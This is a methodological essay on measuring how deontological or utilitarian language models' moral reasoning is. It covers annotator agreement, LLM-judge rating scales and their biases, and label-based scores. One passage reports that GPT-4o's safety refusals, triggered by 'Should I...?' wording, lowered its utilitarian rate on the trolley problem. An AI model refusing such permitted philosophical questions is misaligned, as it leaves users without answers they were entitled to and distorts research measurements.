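| | Answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 64 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.819 |
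| Second student | 8 | 0.812 | 0.896 | 0.833 |
| Figures in the paper's main text | – | 0.845 | 0.859 | 0.820 |

The figures in the main text equal the averages of the two students' results, weighted by the number of answers. The first student's results carry eight-ninths of the weight, so the figures mostly measure how well the judge matched one person.

The students' kappa on the eight shared answers was 0.808, which is high, but eight answers are too few to estimate their agreement precisely. For example, if two readers agree on seven answers out of eight, the 95% interval for their general rate of agreement runs from 53% to 98%.

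The sample was also narrow. All 64 answers came from two of the study's 85 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and in every answer the model reasoned before deciding. One of the study's main findings is that explanations written after a decision contain more consequentialist reasons, but the students checked none of those explanations. The judge was given only the reasoning and the same prompt in both conditions, so it may have been equally accurate in both, but nobody tested this.

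The students also did not test whether each rationale belongs to the theory the list assigns it. The list counts saving the vulnerable as deontological, although Samway and colleagues grant that it can also be consequentialist if it reduces overall harm. Two readers can therefore agree that an answer appeals to vulnerability without knowing which theory the appeal comes from.

Even 30 texts may be too few to measure agreement reliably. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared a legal expert's ratings with those of language models on 30 documents about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Many of the kappas fell between 0.2 and 0.4, a range researchers often call "fair". The researchers estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the same documents and recalculating the score each time. They concluded that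 the scores were unreliable, partly because the sample was small and partly because the models often disagreed with one another or with themselves about the same document.

### A crowd of 112 readers

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) recruited many more readers for *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. Language models judged moral dilemmas alone or after discussing them in groups of two or three. Each model wrote an argument ending with a score from 1 to 7, usually for how morally acceptable the harmful act was. The researchers used this score to measure how utilitarian the model was and found that it was higher in groups.

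To check the scores, the researchers showed about 1% of the arguments to 112 people in the United States who had passed an attention test. They sampled the arguments proportionally across kinds of dilemma, models and group conditions. Each person read four arguments, and each argument had two raters. The raters judged how far an argument supported a deontological approach and, separately, a utilitarian one, both from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). They could also answer "unclear", which the researchers treated as a missing rating. Using two scales avoids the ambiguity of a 4 on a single scale, but the opening instructions printed in the paper don't explain either theory.

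Across 134 arguments about dilemmas in which it was clear which choice was utilitarian, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.581 with the readers' average utilitarian ratings. The models were scoring how acceptable an act was, while the readers were scoring an argument about it. Models that found a sacrifice more acceptable also tended to write arguments that readers found more utilitarian, which supports using the models' own scores as a rough measure of how utilitarian their arguments sound. The result isn't evidence that a language-model judge can replace human readers, because no model rated another model's argument in this check.

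The correlation may also be somewhat inflated. In the paper's sample discussion, the arguments end with the model's score. Unless the researchers removed that line, it could have influenced the readers' judgments.

The paper's main text reports that an ethics expert rated a small sample of arguments and a language-model judge rated a larger one, and that the arguments were highly coherent and matched the scores. But the appendices give no sample sizes or agreement figures for either the expert or the judge. Keshmirian and colleagues' poster for the version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reports only the crowd's ratings, so there is no published figure for assessing the judge.

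### How precise the correlations are

The correlation would have been somewhat different with different arguments. To calculate a 95% interval for a correlation r from n arguments, statisticians convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). They then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert the two ends back to correlations. For the crowd check, z is 0.664 and its standard error is 1/√131 = 0.087, so the interval is 0.493 to 0.835 for z and 0.46 to 0.68 for the correlation.

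The table applies the same formula to each kind of dilemma. The correlations are Keshmirian and colleagues' own, and the intervals are calculated here.

| Kind of dilemma | Arguments | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct personal harm | 42 | 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.72 |
| Indirect harm | 29 | 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| Harm through action | 14 | 0.61 | 0.11 to 0.86 |
| Real-world cases of killing | 24 | 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.81 |
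| Real-world cases of lesser harm | 19 | 0.53 | 0.10 to 0.79 |
| Statements about instrumental harm | 6 | −0.39 | −0.91 to 0.61 |
| All | 134 | 0.58 | 0.46 to 0.68 |

The correlation for instrumental harm is based on only six arguments, so its interval covers most of the possible values, including the overall correlation of 0.58. The estimate is negative (−0.393 before rounding), which means that in this sample, the more a model approved of harming people for the greater good, the less utilitarian readers found its argument. But there is no good evidence that the instrumental harm statements differ from the rest. The gap between direct and indirect harm could easily be chance as well.

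The true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows. The formula assumes that the arguments are independent, but each reader rated several of them, and a reader's unusual idea of utilitarianism would affect all of his ratings. Accounting for this kind of dependence widened the interval in a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which 25 people each decided which of two people was morally better in five close comparisons. Participants chose the same person as the models in 78 of the 125 decisions (62%). If all 125 decisions were independent, the 95% interval would be 54% to 70%, which excludes an even split. The researchers instead resampled whole participants, keeping each person's answers together, and got an interval of 49% to 76%, which includes an even split.

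### More answers or more readers

Rating more arguments narrows the interval around a correlation, but halving its width takes roughly four times as many arguments. Random errors in the ratings also pull the correlation towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation. Having more readers rate each argument and averaging their ratings removes some of these errors.

Suppose a single reader's ratings have a reliability of 0.4, which means roughly that two readers' scores correlate at 0.4. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k readers:

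reliability of the average = 0.4k / (1 + 0.4(k − 1))

For two readers this is 0.8/1.4 = 0.57. The reliability limits how strongly the average can correlate with anything else, because

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the other measure has no random error and the true correlation is perfect, the observed correlation equals the square root of the readers' reliability.

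| Readers per argument | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

With two readers per argument, as in the crowd check, the ceiling would be 0.76. The observed 0.581 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.77 (0.581/0.76). If the models' own scores had a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling would fall to 0.68 and the estimated true correlation would rise to 0.86. These figures depend on the assumed 0.4, which could be too high or too low. The published correlation uses the average of two ratings, which does not show how far apart they were. Researchers who have both ratings for each argument can calculate the reliability and should report it with the correlation.

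The 112 participants could give 448 pairs of ratings, enough for two readers on 224 arguments or ten readers on about 45. Suppose again that one reader's reliability is 0.4 and the true correlation is 0.77. After correction for attenuation, the first design would give a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.88, and the second about 0.57 to 0.90. Two readers per argument are therefore enough to estimate a correlation if researchers know the reliability well. When each answer's score matters, as in a reference set for testing judges, it makes more sense to have many readers score fewer answers.

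More readers don't help with errors that they all share, such as taking a rule-utilitarian argument for a deontological one.

### When disagreement is an error

These formulas treat all disagreement between readers as random error, and some of it is. A reader may skip a sentence, mix up the ends of the scale or score the verdict when the codebook asks for reasons. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by having readers score some answers twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first score. If a reader's two scores differ, at least one is probably a random error. When two readers each repeat their own scores but disagree with each other, they understand the answer or the codebook differently.

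Two readers could easily differ in this way over the constructed footbridge answer, which warns that no one could feel safe if people could be "sacrificed" to save a larger number. Researchers can ask both readers which words and which definition they based their scores on. If one cites the refusal to push the man, that reader has scored the verdict by mistake. If both can defend their readings from the text, the researchers can add a ruling to the codebook or record that the answer is ambiguous. A ruling makes later scores more consistent, but it doesn't show that the rejected interpretation was unreasonable.

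Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, also distinguish plausible minority views from poor performance. Their annotators are language models, which rate the acceptability of conduct in everyday dilemmas from 0 to 1 under each of five approaches to morality, including deontology and utilitarianism. An algorithm uses all the scores to estimate how likely it is that the conduct in each case is acceptable. It then estimates how reliably each annotator's scores separate the acceptable cases from the others, gives the more reliable annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

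This limits the damage from careless annotators, but it can also penalise an annotator who is right when most others are wrong. Yuan and colleagues accept that their result is a shared reference point and not the moral truth. The drawback could be serious in a panel that classifies arguments by theory. If one philosopher recognised rule-utilitarian arguments and the other nine members were lay readers who didn't, the philosopher would look like the least reliable member.

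Separating the answers on which readers agree from those on which they don't is often more informative. In Zhang and colleagues' data, all three annotators gave the same level to 191 of the 229 acts, and the language model's label matched theirs on 187 of these, or 98%. On the other 38 acts, it matched the median on only 20, or 53%. So 18 of the model's 22 mismatches were on acts that also divided the annotators. A judge that departs from a score all the readers share has probably made a mistake, but when the readers are divided, its score may be another reasonable reading, and a mismatch with their median is only weak evidence against it.

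## Seven-point ratings from a language-model judge

Researchers often use a language model to rate answers that people don't have time to read. This practice draws heavily on research on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it writes. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate open-ended answers from 1 to 10 for how much they showed the steered behaviour. A rating from 1 (deontological) to 7 (utilitarian) applies the same idea to answers to moral questions.

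Ratings suit free text because the judge needs no list of options, and a graded score can show that an answer leans towards one theory without fully belonging to it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, also note that judges are fast and cheap, and that researchers can easily change the rubric. Rating can still be expensive, since rating each of Samway and colleagues' answers ten times would take about 4.3 million model calls.

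*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) criticises a 2025 study of liberal and conservative answers in which GPT-4o rated free text on a 7-point scale and people annotated only 21 samples. It adds that even with human annotation, it is hard to quantify how deontological or utilitarian a free-text answer is. More annotation would meet the first objection, but the second is harder to meet because it depends on whether anyone can define the difference between a 5 and a 6.

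### What goes into the prompt

A judge needs to see the dilemma as well as the answer. "I would do nothing" means rejecting the sacrifice if the speaker could push the man off the footbridge, but allowing it if a stranger is about to push him and the speaker could intervene.

Like a human reader, the judge shouldn't see the tested model's name, any score in the answer, or earlier ratings. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), judges scored answers from 0 to 5. Some prompts gave no history, some described the answer as a revision, and some also included an earlier score drawn at random. An independent judge would give the same average in all three conditions. The paper concludes that prior scores compromise independence, but the third condition also added an attempt number, so the earlier score may not be the only cause.

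Showing the judge several answers together creates a similar problem. The prompt in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) presents three versions of a situation at once and tells the model to consider how much the added emotions change the situation's moral acceptability. This makes sense for studying contrasts, but it also suggests to the model that the ratings should differ. Giving the judge one answer per call is safer for absolute scores.

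*Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark of the values that AI agents act on, has some scoring rules worth borrowing. Raters judge only observable behaviour, not inferred intent, and record evidence for every score. They also give the lower defensible score when a case is ambiguous, which suits the benchmark because its items are scored from 0 to 2 for how far an agent adhered to a value. On a scale from deontological to utilitarian, that rule would make every ambiguous answer look more deontological.

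### The same answer at 2 and at 6

The sample rubric below has two versions. A researcher would put only one of them in the prompt.

| Score | Score the verdict | Score the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the harmful act however many people it would save | Appeals only to duties, rights or rules that hold whatever the outcome |
| 2 | Rejects the act in this case | Rests on duty and mentions welfare only in passing |
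| 3 | Leans against the act | Uses both, but duty carries more weight |
| 4 | Finds the two options equally good | Gives both equal weight |
| 5 | Leans towards the act | Uses both, but welfare carries more weight |
| 6 | Accepts the act in this case | Rests on welfare and mentions duty only in passing |
| 7 | Holds that the act is required | Appeals only to welfare, including rules justified by their effects on welfare |

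Both versions also need separate codes for refusals and for other answers that don't fit the scale. Without a refusal code, the judge could score refusals as deontological. An earlier study had found GPT-4o less utilitarian than the reasoning model o1-mini. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) attributes GPT-4o's low rate of utilitarian answers on the trolley problem to safety refusals triggered by the wording "Should I...?"

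The constructed footbridge answer was: "I would not push him. If people could be sacrificed whenever the numbers favoured it, no one could feel safe." Scored by hand, it gets a 2 under the verdict version, because the speaker rejects the push but doesn't say what he would do if it saved a thousand people. The same answer gets a 6 under the reasons version, because its argument rests on how safe people feel, and "sacrificed" at most hints that pushing would wrong the man.

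If the prompt is only "How utilitarian is this answer, from 1 to 7?", the judge has to pick one of these readings. Such prompts are common in steering research. For example, Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, had GPT-4 score answers from 0 to 10 and described the behaviour to it, but not the individual points. The prompt in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment* does describe all seven points of its scale, from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable". Keshmirian and colleagues gave their human readers a word for each point, such as "slightly" for 2 and "somewhat" for 3. Single words help less than full descriptions, because a judge could still take "somewhat utilitarian" to refer to the verdict, the number of welfare reasons or their weight.

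None of these studies compares the same scale with and without descriptions, so they don't show whether descriptions help. There is more evidence on the number of points. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use long-term memories, tried rubrics with 5 to 10 points on 30 samples. Its three judges, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok-4-Fast, reached exact agreement most often on the 5-point rubric. Having fewer scores to choose from tends to raise exact agreement, but the 5-point rubric also had the lowest variance after adjusting for scale length.

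Li and colleagues compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 with six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if a judge gives equivalent scores on every scale. The correlation averaged 0.96 on MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios, but only 0.74 on open-ended questions from the benchmark MT-Bench. The MoralChoice result is encouraging, but some of its scenarios have little moral ambiguity, and judging whether an argument is deontological or utilitarian is a different task. The 0–5 scale matched human ratings best overall, but the study didn't include a 7-point scale.

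### From printed text to a score

The judge can give only a number or explain its rating first. An explanation that quotes the words that support the rating lets researchers catch some mistakes, such as quoting a decision ("I would not push him") when the rubric asks for reasons. But the explanation may not show what produced the rating, and asking for it may change the rating. Researchers can measure that change by having the judge rate a sample of answers with and without explanations.

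Researchers must also choose a temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. At 0, the model is supposed to pick the most probable word every time. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran seven judges twice at temperature 0 with identical prompts. The two scores matched between 64% and 98% of the time, depending on the judge and the benchmark. GPT-5.4 gave the same score both times for 86% of ratings on one 5-point scale and 74% on a 10-point scale.

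Repeated ratings reveal more of the variation at higher temperatures. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten scores per response at temperature 0.7 from judges that included Llama 70B and InternLM2.5 20B. At least a fifth of the scores differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response. Temperature may matter less for accuracy. On the 0–5 scale, the match between human ratings and those of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed when Li and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.

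Repeated runs also help find faults in the rubric. If five runs on the constructed answer gave 2, 2, 6, 2 and 6, the mean of 3.6 would not be worth reporting, because the judge is scoring the verdict in some runs and the reasons in others. Scores of 5, 6, 6, 6 and 5 would look more like ordinary noise, and averaging them would be reasonable.

A program then has to extract the number. If the judge prints "6 out of 7", a program that takes the last digit will record a 7. Asking for a fixed format, with the score on a separate line, prevents most such errors. Researchers need to set a rule in advance for handling the rest.

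Keshmirian and colleagues fully describe their rules for handling invalid and fractional scores. Their scores came from the tested models themselves, but a judge's output needs such rules too. Of 51,090 scores, they discarded 39 that weren't numbers and 250 outside the range from 1 to 7. Another 1,258 were fractions such as 3.5, which they rounded with R's standard function. It rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 3.5 and 4.5 both become 4. Rounding affected only 2.5% of scores, so it can't have mattered much. But if a judge often gave halves, this rounding would make it appear to favour the midpoint, so it would be better to keep the halves or forbid them in the prompt.

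### Scores that bunch together

Language-model judges often use only part of a scale. In *Reference-Free Rating*, quality scores for responses clustered near the top, which produced many ties. Each test pair contained a preferred response and a rejected one. On a 5-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%.

Other studies find that judges avoid both ends of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence for this comes from summaries, dialogue and instruction-following. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured the effect in 1,548 essay ratings. For each one-point rise in the reference score, the judges' scores rose by 0.29 points (a judge called Jev Score) to 0.44 points (a Gemini model). Ordinary noise in one rater's scores would also shrink this increase,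 but would leave it above 0.50 points.

If a judge of moral answers compressed its scores as much, two models whose true averages were 2 and 6 would appear only 1.2 to 1.8 points apart. Because the judge rarely gives a 1 or a 7, a reader might wrongly conclude that the models have similar moral views. Researchers can check for this by having the judge rate answers that plainly belong at each end of the scale.

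### Turning the scale around

The numbers on a rubric should be arbitrary labels for the descriptions beside them. Kim and colleagues tested this by reversing the numbers but keeping the descriptions in place, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They then converted the reversed scores back and compared them with the original scores. On a 7-point scale, the conversion is 8 minus the score.

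If a judge's ratings vary from run to run, some will change after a reversal even if the numbers have no effect. The researchers therefore subtracted the agreement after reversal from the agreement between two identical runs. The table gives the results for four of their judges, which rated summaries on a 5-point scale.

| Judge | Same score on an identical run | Same score after reversal | Loss, in percentage points |
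|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |

Gemma's ratings were the most repeatable of the four, but they depended on the numbering far more than those of Qwen3.5-27B or GPT-5.4. A researcher who checked only repeated runs would probably have chosen Gemma as the judge. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the numbering caused some extra disagreement in 34 of 35 combinations.

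The remedy is to score each answer in both directions and average the two results. Suppose a judge tends to give high numbers and gives a 5 to an answer that deserves a 4. It may also give a 5 on the reversed scale, which converts to a 3, so the average is 4. The two errors won't always cancel exactly, but averaging both directions brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of the 14 combinations where Kim and colleagues could check this.

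None of their benchmarks measures which moral theory an answer uses. The effect could be smaller for that kind of rating, because people usually take a high number to mean "good", and neither end of this scale means "good". But a judge might treat one theory as better than the other. Researchers can test for this by making 7 the deontological end in half of the calls.

### Length, family and loaded words

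Earlier studies reviewed by Li and colleagues found that language-model judges give higher scores to longer and more elaborate responses, sometimes reward fluency over accuracy, and score text from the same model unusually high. Those studies mostly measured quality, and the effect of these biases on a score for moral orientation is less obvious. A long answer has more room to mention both duty and welfare, so length could pull scores towards the middle. A bias towards text from the judge's own model family would not shift scores in a clear direction unless the judge also preferred one moral theory.

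The most relevant test on moral text is in Xu and Sun (2026), *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. Three small models answered moral dilemmas with instructions or steering meant to produce Kantian or utilitarian reasoning. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer separately for each theory. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the standard the answer used, for applying that standard to the situation, and for how well it supported the conclusion. Xu and Sun divided the total by six to get a score from 0 to 1.

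They also altered some answers to test whether the judge would respond correctly. Naming a theory without applying it earned no credit for application, and neither did reasoning about a different situation. Padding an answer or duplicating its text changed the application score by less than a tolerance set in advance. These are good results, but they come from one judge using a much more detailed rubric than "rate this from 1 to 7".

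One of the tested models, Qwen3.5-9B, belonged to the same family as the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 rescored some of the answers and gave lower Kantian scores on average than the Qwen judge. The gap was 0.34 for the Qwen model, 0.26 for a Llama model and 0.39 for an OLMo model. If the judge had been biased towards its own family, the gap should have been largest for the Qwen model. Xu and Sun's test of differences between the steering vectors' effects also found no such bias.

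In a more worrying printed example, OLMo-3-7B was asked about a student suspected of cheating. It recommended discussing the matter and following school policy, and wrote that falsifying evidence would be dishonest and could harm an innocent student or undermine trust. Qwen3.5-27B gave this answer five out of six points each for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. That seems generous for a conventional answer that states neither theory's principle. Words such as "dishonest" and "harm" may partly explain the scores.

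No published study appears to have tested whether words such as "duty" or "greater good" change a judge's score when the moral argument stays the same. A simple test would use sets of four answers that all reach the same verdict but pair each kind of argument, deontological or utilitarian, with each kind of vocabulary.

| Argument | In the language of duty | In the language of welfare |
|---|---|---|
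| Deontological | "I have a duty not to kill him, however many people it would save." | "He has not agreed to die, so I may not kill him even for the greater good." |
| Utilitarian | "My duty is to follow the rule that keeps people safest, and it forbids pushing him." | "A rule against pushing him serves the greater good, because it keeps people safest." |

Philosophers would first check that each row keeps the same argument. Suppose the judge was told to score reasons and gave the top row 1 and 3 and the bottom row 4 and 6. Changing the argument would raise the average by 3 points, from 2 to 5. Changing the vocabulary would raise it by 2 points, from 2.5 to 4.5, although it should make almost no difference. Researchers would need many such sets, with different dilemmas and phrases, to be sure that the effect didn't come from one odd sentence.

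### Why averages can mislead

A mean of 4 can hide an even split between 1s and 7s. A mean also treats every step on the scale as equal. In the reasons version of the sample rubric, duty goes from a real consideration at 5 to a passing mention at 6. That may be a bigger change than the step from 4 to 5, where utilitarian reasons only begin to outweigh deontological ones.

Suppose all of model A's answers score 5, while half of model B's score 3 and half score 6. A's mean is 5 and B's is 4.5, so A looks more utilitarian. Now suppose the step from 5 to 6 is three times as large as the other steps. A score of 6 is then equivalent to an 8 on an evenly spaced scale, and B's mean becomes 5.5, so B looks more utilitarian even though the judge gave the same scores.

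Ordinal regression avoids this assumption by using only the order of the scores. For each point k from 1 to 6, it models the odds that a score is at or below k. In its simplest form, with two groups of answers, the equation is:

log odds(score ≤ k) = κₖ − β × group

Here "group" is 0 for one set of answers and 1 for the other. The six values κₖ mark the boundaries between neighbouring scores on an underlying scale. The regression estimates these boundaries from the data, so they can be any distance apart. β is the shift between the two groups on that scale, and a positive β means the group coded 1 tends to score higher.

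Keshmirian and colleagues used this method to estimate how group discussion affected the ratings given by the models they tested. They added a term for each dilemma because some sacrifices are easier to accept than others. They also let the effect of repeating a dilemma vary between dilemmas, which improved the fit.

The estimate of β was 0.31, so discussion multiplied the odds of scoring above any given point by e^0.31, or about 1.36. For example, if 60% of the solo ratings for a dilemma were above 3, the model would predict 67% after discussion. If 10% were above 6, it would predict 13%. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, β was 0.59, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

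The method assumes that β is the same at every boundary. This assumption fails badly when one model's answers all score 4 and the other's split evenly between 1 and 7. The second model's scores below 4 balance those above it, so the estimated shift is zero, and so is the difference between the means. Only the number of answers at each score would show how the models differ.

### When the judge is withdrawn

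Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in a study published in January 2026, and Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in one published that November. Companies can withdraw hosted models like these at any time, and outsiders then can't rerun the original ratings. Anyone planning a replication should check the provider's current list of retired models and record the exact version used, since one product name can cover several versions.

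Scores from a new judge can't be compared directly with scores from an old one. In Xu and Sun's study, Claude Opus 4.6 scored answers 0.26 to 0.39 lower than Qwen3.5-27B did for Kantian reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a 7-point scale, that gap would be about 1.6 to 2.3 points. The two judges also ranked the answers differently, with correlations of only 0.22 to 0.34 for the Kantian score and 0.43 to 0.68 for the utilitarian score. Changing only the judge between two papers could therefore make it seem that a tested model's moral views had changed.

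Comparisons made with a single judge, such as a finding that one model is more utilitarian than another, can be easier to replicate with a new judge than absolute scores, such as an average of 5.2. For example, ratings from both judges supported Xu and Sun's main result, that instructions separated the two theories while steering vectors did not.

Newer or larger judges aren't always better. GPT-5.4's scores depended much less on how the scale was numbered than GPT-4o-mini's did, but GPT-5.4 repeated its scores less often on several benchmarks. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was more sensitive to reversal than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of Kim and colleagues' five benchmarks.

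Researchers can prepare for a judge's withdrawal by publishing the tested models' answers, the full prompt and every raw score, so that others can rate the same texts with another judge. While the old and new judges are both available, researchers can run them on the same answers and measure how much their ratings differ. An open-weight judge such as Qwen3.5-27B is safer for long projects, because researchers can keep a copy that no company can withdraw.

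## Labelling reasons and comparing pairs of answers

A judge that rates answers from 1 to 7 has to decide how large each step on the scale is. Researchers can avoid this by giving the judge a simpler task, either labelling the reasons in an answer or choosing the more utilitarian of two answers. They then calculate a score from its labels or choices.

### Sixteen reasons for saving someone

The fullest example of labelling is MoralLens, the method behind Samway and colleagues' study of self-driving cars. The two groups are the same size in half of its 640 dilemmas. The researchers wrote their list of 16 rationales after reading roughly 100 answers from various models.

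| Counted as consequentialist | Whom to save | Counted as deontological | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Number of Lives | The larger group | Egalitarianism | Whichever choice treats everyone as morally equal |
| Max Life Length | Those likely to live longer | Pick Randomly | Either group, at random |
| Max Future Contribution | Those who could contribute most to society | Save the Vulnerable | The more vulnerable |
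| Max Past Contribution | Those who have contributed more | Save the Underprivileged | The disadvantaged |
| Max Dependents | Those with more people depending on them | Retributive Justice | The innocent before serious wrongdoers |
| Max Inspiration | Those whose survival would inspire others | Appeal to Law | Whoever the law favours |
| Max Hope | The weaker, so that everyone has a better chance of surviving | Animal Rights | Animals count too |
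| Save the Strong | The stronger, who are likelier to survive | Favor Humans | Humans before animals |

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the tested model's reasoning and the definitions of the labels. It writes a short analysis and then lists every label that applies, with the most relevant first. If none applies, it answers "Other". Answers received 1.72 labels on average.

The first label has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. If C, D and O are the total weights of an answer's consequentialist, deontological and other labels, its score is:

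CDGap = (C − D) / (C + D + O)

The score runs from −1, when all the reasons are deontological, to +1, when all are consequentialist. An answer with "Max Number of Lives" first and "Egalitarianism" second gets (1 − 0.5)/1.5 = 0.33. It gets −0.33 if the labels are in the opposite order.

The two versions of the paper define this score differently. The formula in the conference version adds up the weighted labels without dividing by their total weight, so its result could fall far outside the range from −1 to +1. The formula above includes the missing division. In their preprint, Samway and colleagues instead subtract the share of deontological labels from the share of consequentialist ones and mention no weights, which would give the example a 0. Several statistics are identical in both versions, so the researchers probably changed the description and not the calculation. They also considered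 counting only the first label, which would give the example a 1. Because these definitions can produce different scores, anyone who reuses the score should publish the code or a worked example with it.

Labels are easier to check than ratings because a reader can look for the stated reason in the text. In one of the paper's printed examples, a model has to choose between five men and five homeless people. In its reasoning, a random choice is the least biased, but it then slightly favours the group with higher social standing. The judge's labels are "Pick Randomly" and "Save the Underprivileged". A reader can see that the second label is wrong without using a theory of ethics, whereas a mistaken 3 on a 7-point scale would be much harder to spot.

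### Assigning the labels to theories

The score can mislead even when a judge labels every reason correctly, because the researchers decided beforehand which theory each label belongs to. Samway and colleagues call their classification heuristic and grant that "Save the Vulnerable" could belong to either theory. An answer with only that label scores −1, but it would score +1 if they had assigned the label to consequentialism.

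"Egalitarianism" is at least as doubtful. Utilitarians also hold that everyone's welfare counts equally, and the models that cited this rationale more often also tended to save the larger group more often. The answer that mentions the number of lives first and equality second could get three different scores:

| "Egalitarianism" counts as | Score |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0.67 |
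| Consequentialist | 1.00 |

This choice could affect one of the study's main findings. Every model gave more deontological reasons when the groups were the same size than when the sizes differed. The gap was wider for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Samway and colleagues conclude that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation.

But a model that cares only about the number of lives can get opposite scores without changing its moral view. When one group is larger, it saves that group and scores +1. When the groups are equal, it has no reason to prefer either, so it says that all the lives count the same and picks at random. The judge would label those reasons "Egalitarianism" and "Pick Randomly", which both count as deontological, so the model scores −1. Something similar happens in another printed example, where a model choosing between two criminals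 and two women writes that neither group has priority from "a utilitarian perspective", and the judge gives the answer these same two labels. The researchers could test how much of the finding depends on these labels by moving them to "Other" and recalculating the scores, which would need no new model calls.

### Reasons that aren't on the list

The constructed footbridge answer includes the worry that "no one could feel safe", which fits none of the eight consequentialist labels and none of the deontological ones. A careful judge would therefore answer "Other", for a score of 0. An answer that gives equal weight to both theories would also score close to 0. A less careful judge might choose "Egalitarianism", since the danger threatens everyone, for a score of −1. Samway and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they note that what they call consequentialism is often only act utilitarianism.

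The list also has no label for the most common deontological reason in the footbridge case, that pushing the man would violate his rights or use him as a means. In the car dilemmas somebody dies whichever way the car goes, so models had few chances to give that reason. The judge chose "Other" for an average of only 1.8% of a model's answers, which suggests that the list suits those dilemmas, though it may not suit others. For a new set of dilemmas, researchers need to read a sample of answers and write new labels, such as "violates his rights", "uses him as a means" and "makes everyone less safe". If they publish how often each label occurs, readers who disagree with the grouping can group the labels differently.

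Another option is to have the judge divide each passage between whole theories instead of labelling specific reasons. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models reason in four steps. For each step, a judge divided 100 points among five theories, including Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. The same theory led at all four steps in only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers, so a single label for the whole answer would usually have hidden a change. The prompt may have encouraged some of this switching, because its third step was to consider several perspectives.

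Dividing points among theories preserves a mixture of reasons, but the evidence that the judge divides them as humans would is weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.859 between the judge's points and those of human annotators, where 1 means identical proportions. The leading theory often got about 35 points, so a typical split might be 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5. Giving every theory 20 points without reading the text would produce a similarity of 0.89 with that split. It would be more informative to report how often the judge and the annotators gave the most points to the same theory.

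The constructed answer would still be hard to score, because rule utilitarianism isn't among the five theories. A judge could justifiably give most of the points to contractualism, under which a principle is acceptable only if no one could reasonably reject it. People who would live in fear under a rule allowing such sacrifices would have good grounds to reject it.

### Labels the tested model gives itself

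Researchers can also do without a judge by having the tested model name its own theory and counting the names. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan and colleagues gave three small models summaries of everyday conflicts from Reddit. Each model first classified the narrator's behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, then wrote a one-sentence reason that had to begin "From a [ethical framework] perspective" and name either deontology or utilitarianism. Before any steering, Llama-2-7B-Chat named utilitarianism in 61% of usable answers, Yi-1.5-6B in 59% and Vicuna-7B in 82%.

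These figures show which theory a model names when it has to name one, but not whether it would have reasoned that way without the instruction or whether the rest of the sentence fits the name. To test the fit, the researchers showed readers 100 sentences from Llama and 100 from Vicuna. The readers found the reason consistent with the named theory in 81% of Llama's sentences and 85% of Vicuna's. They only had to approve a name they had already seen, which can inflate agreement.

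The format also excludes answers that discuss both theories. The researchers discarded these, although an answer that weighs duty against welfare may be the model's most accurate account of the dilemma.

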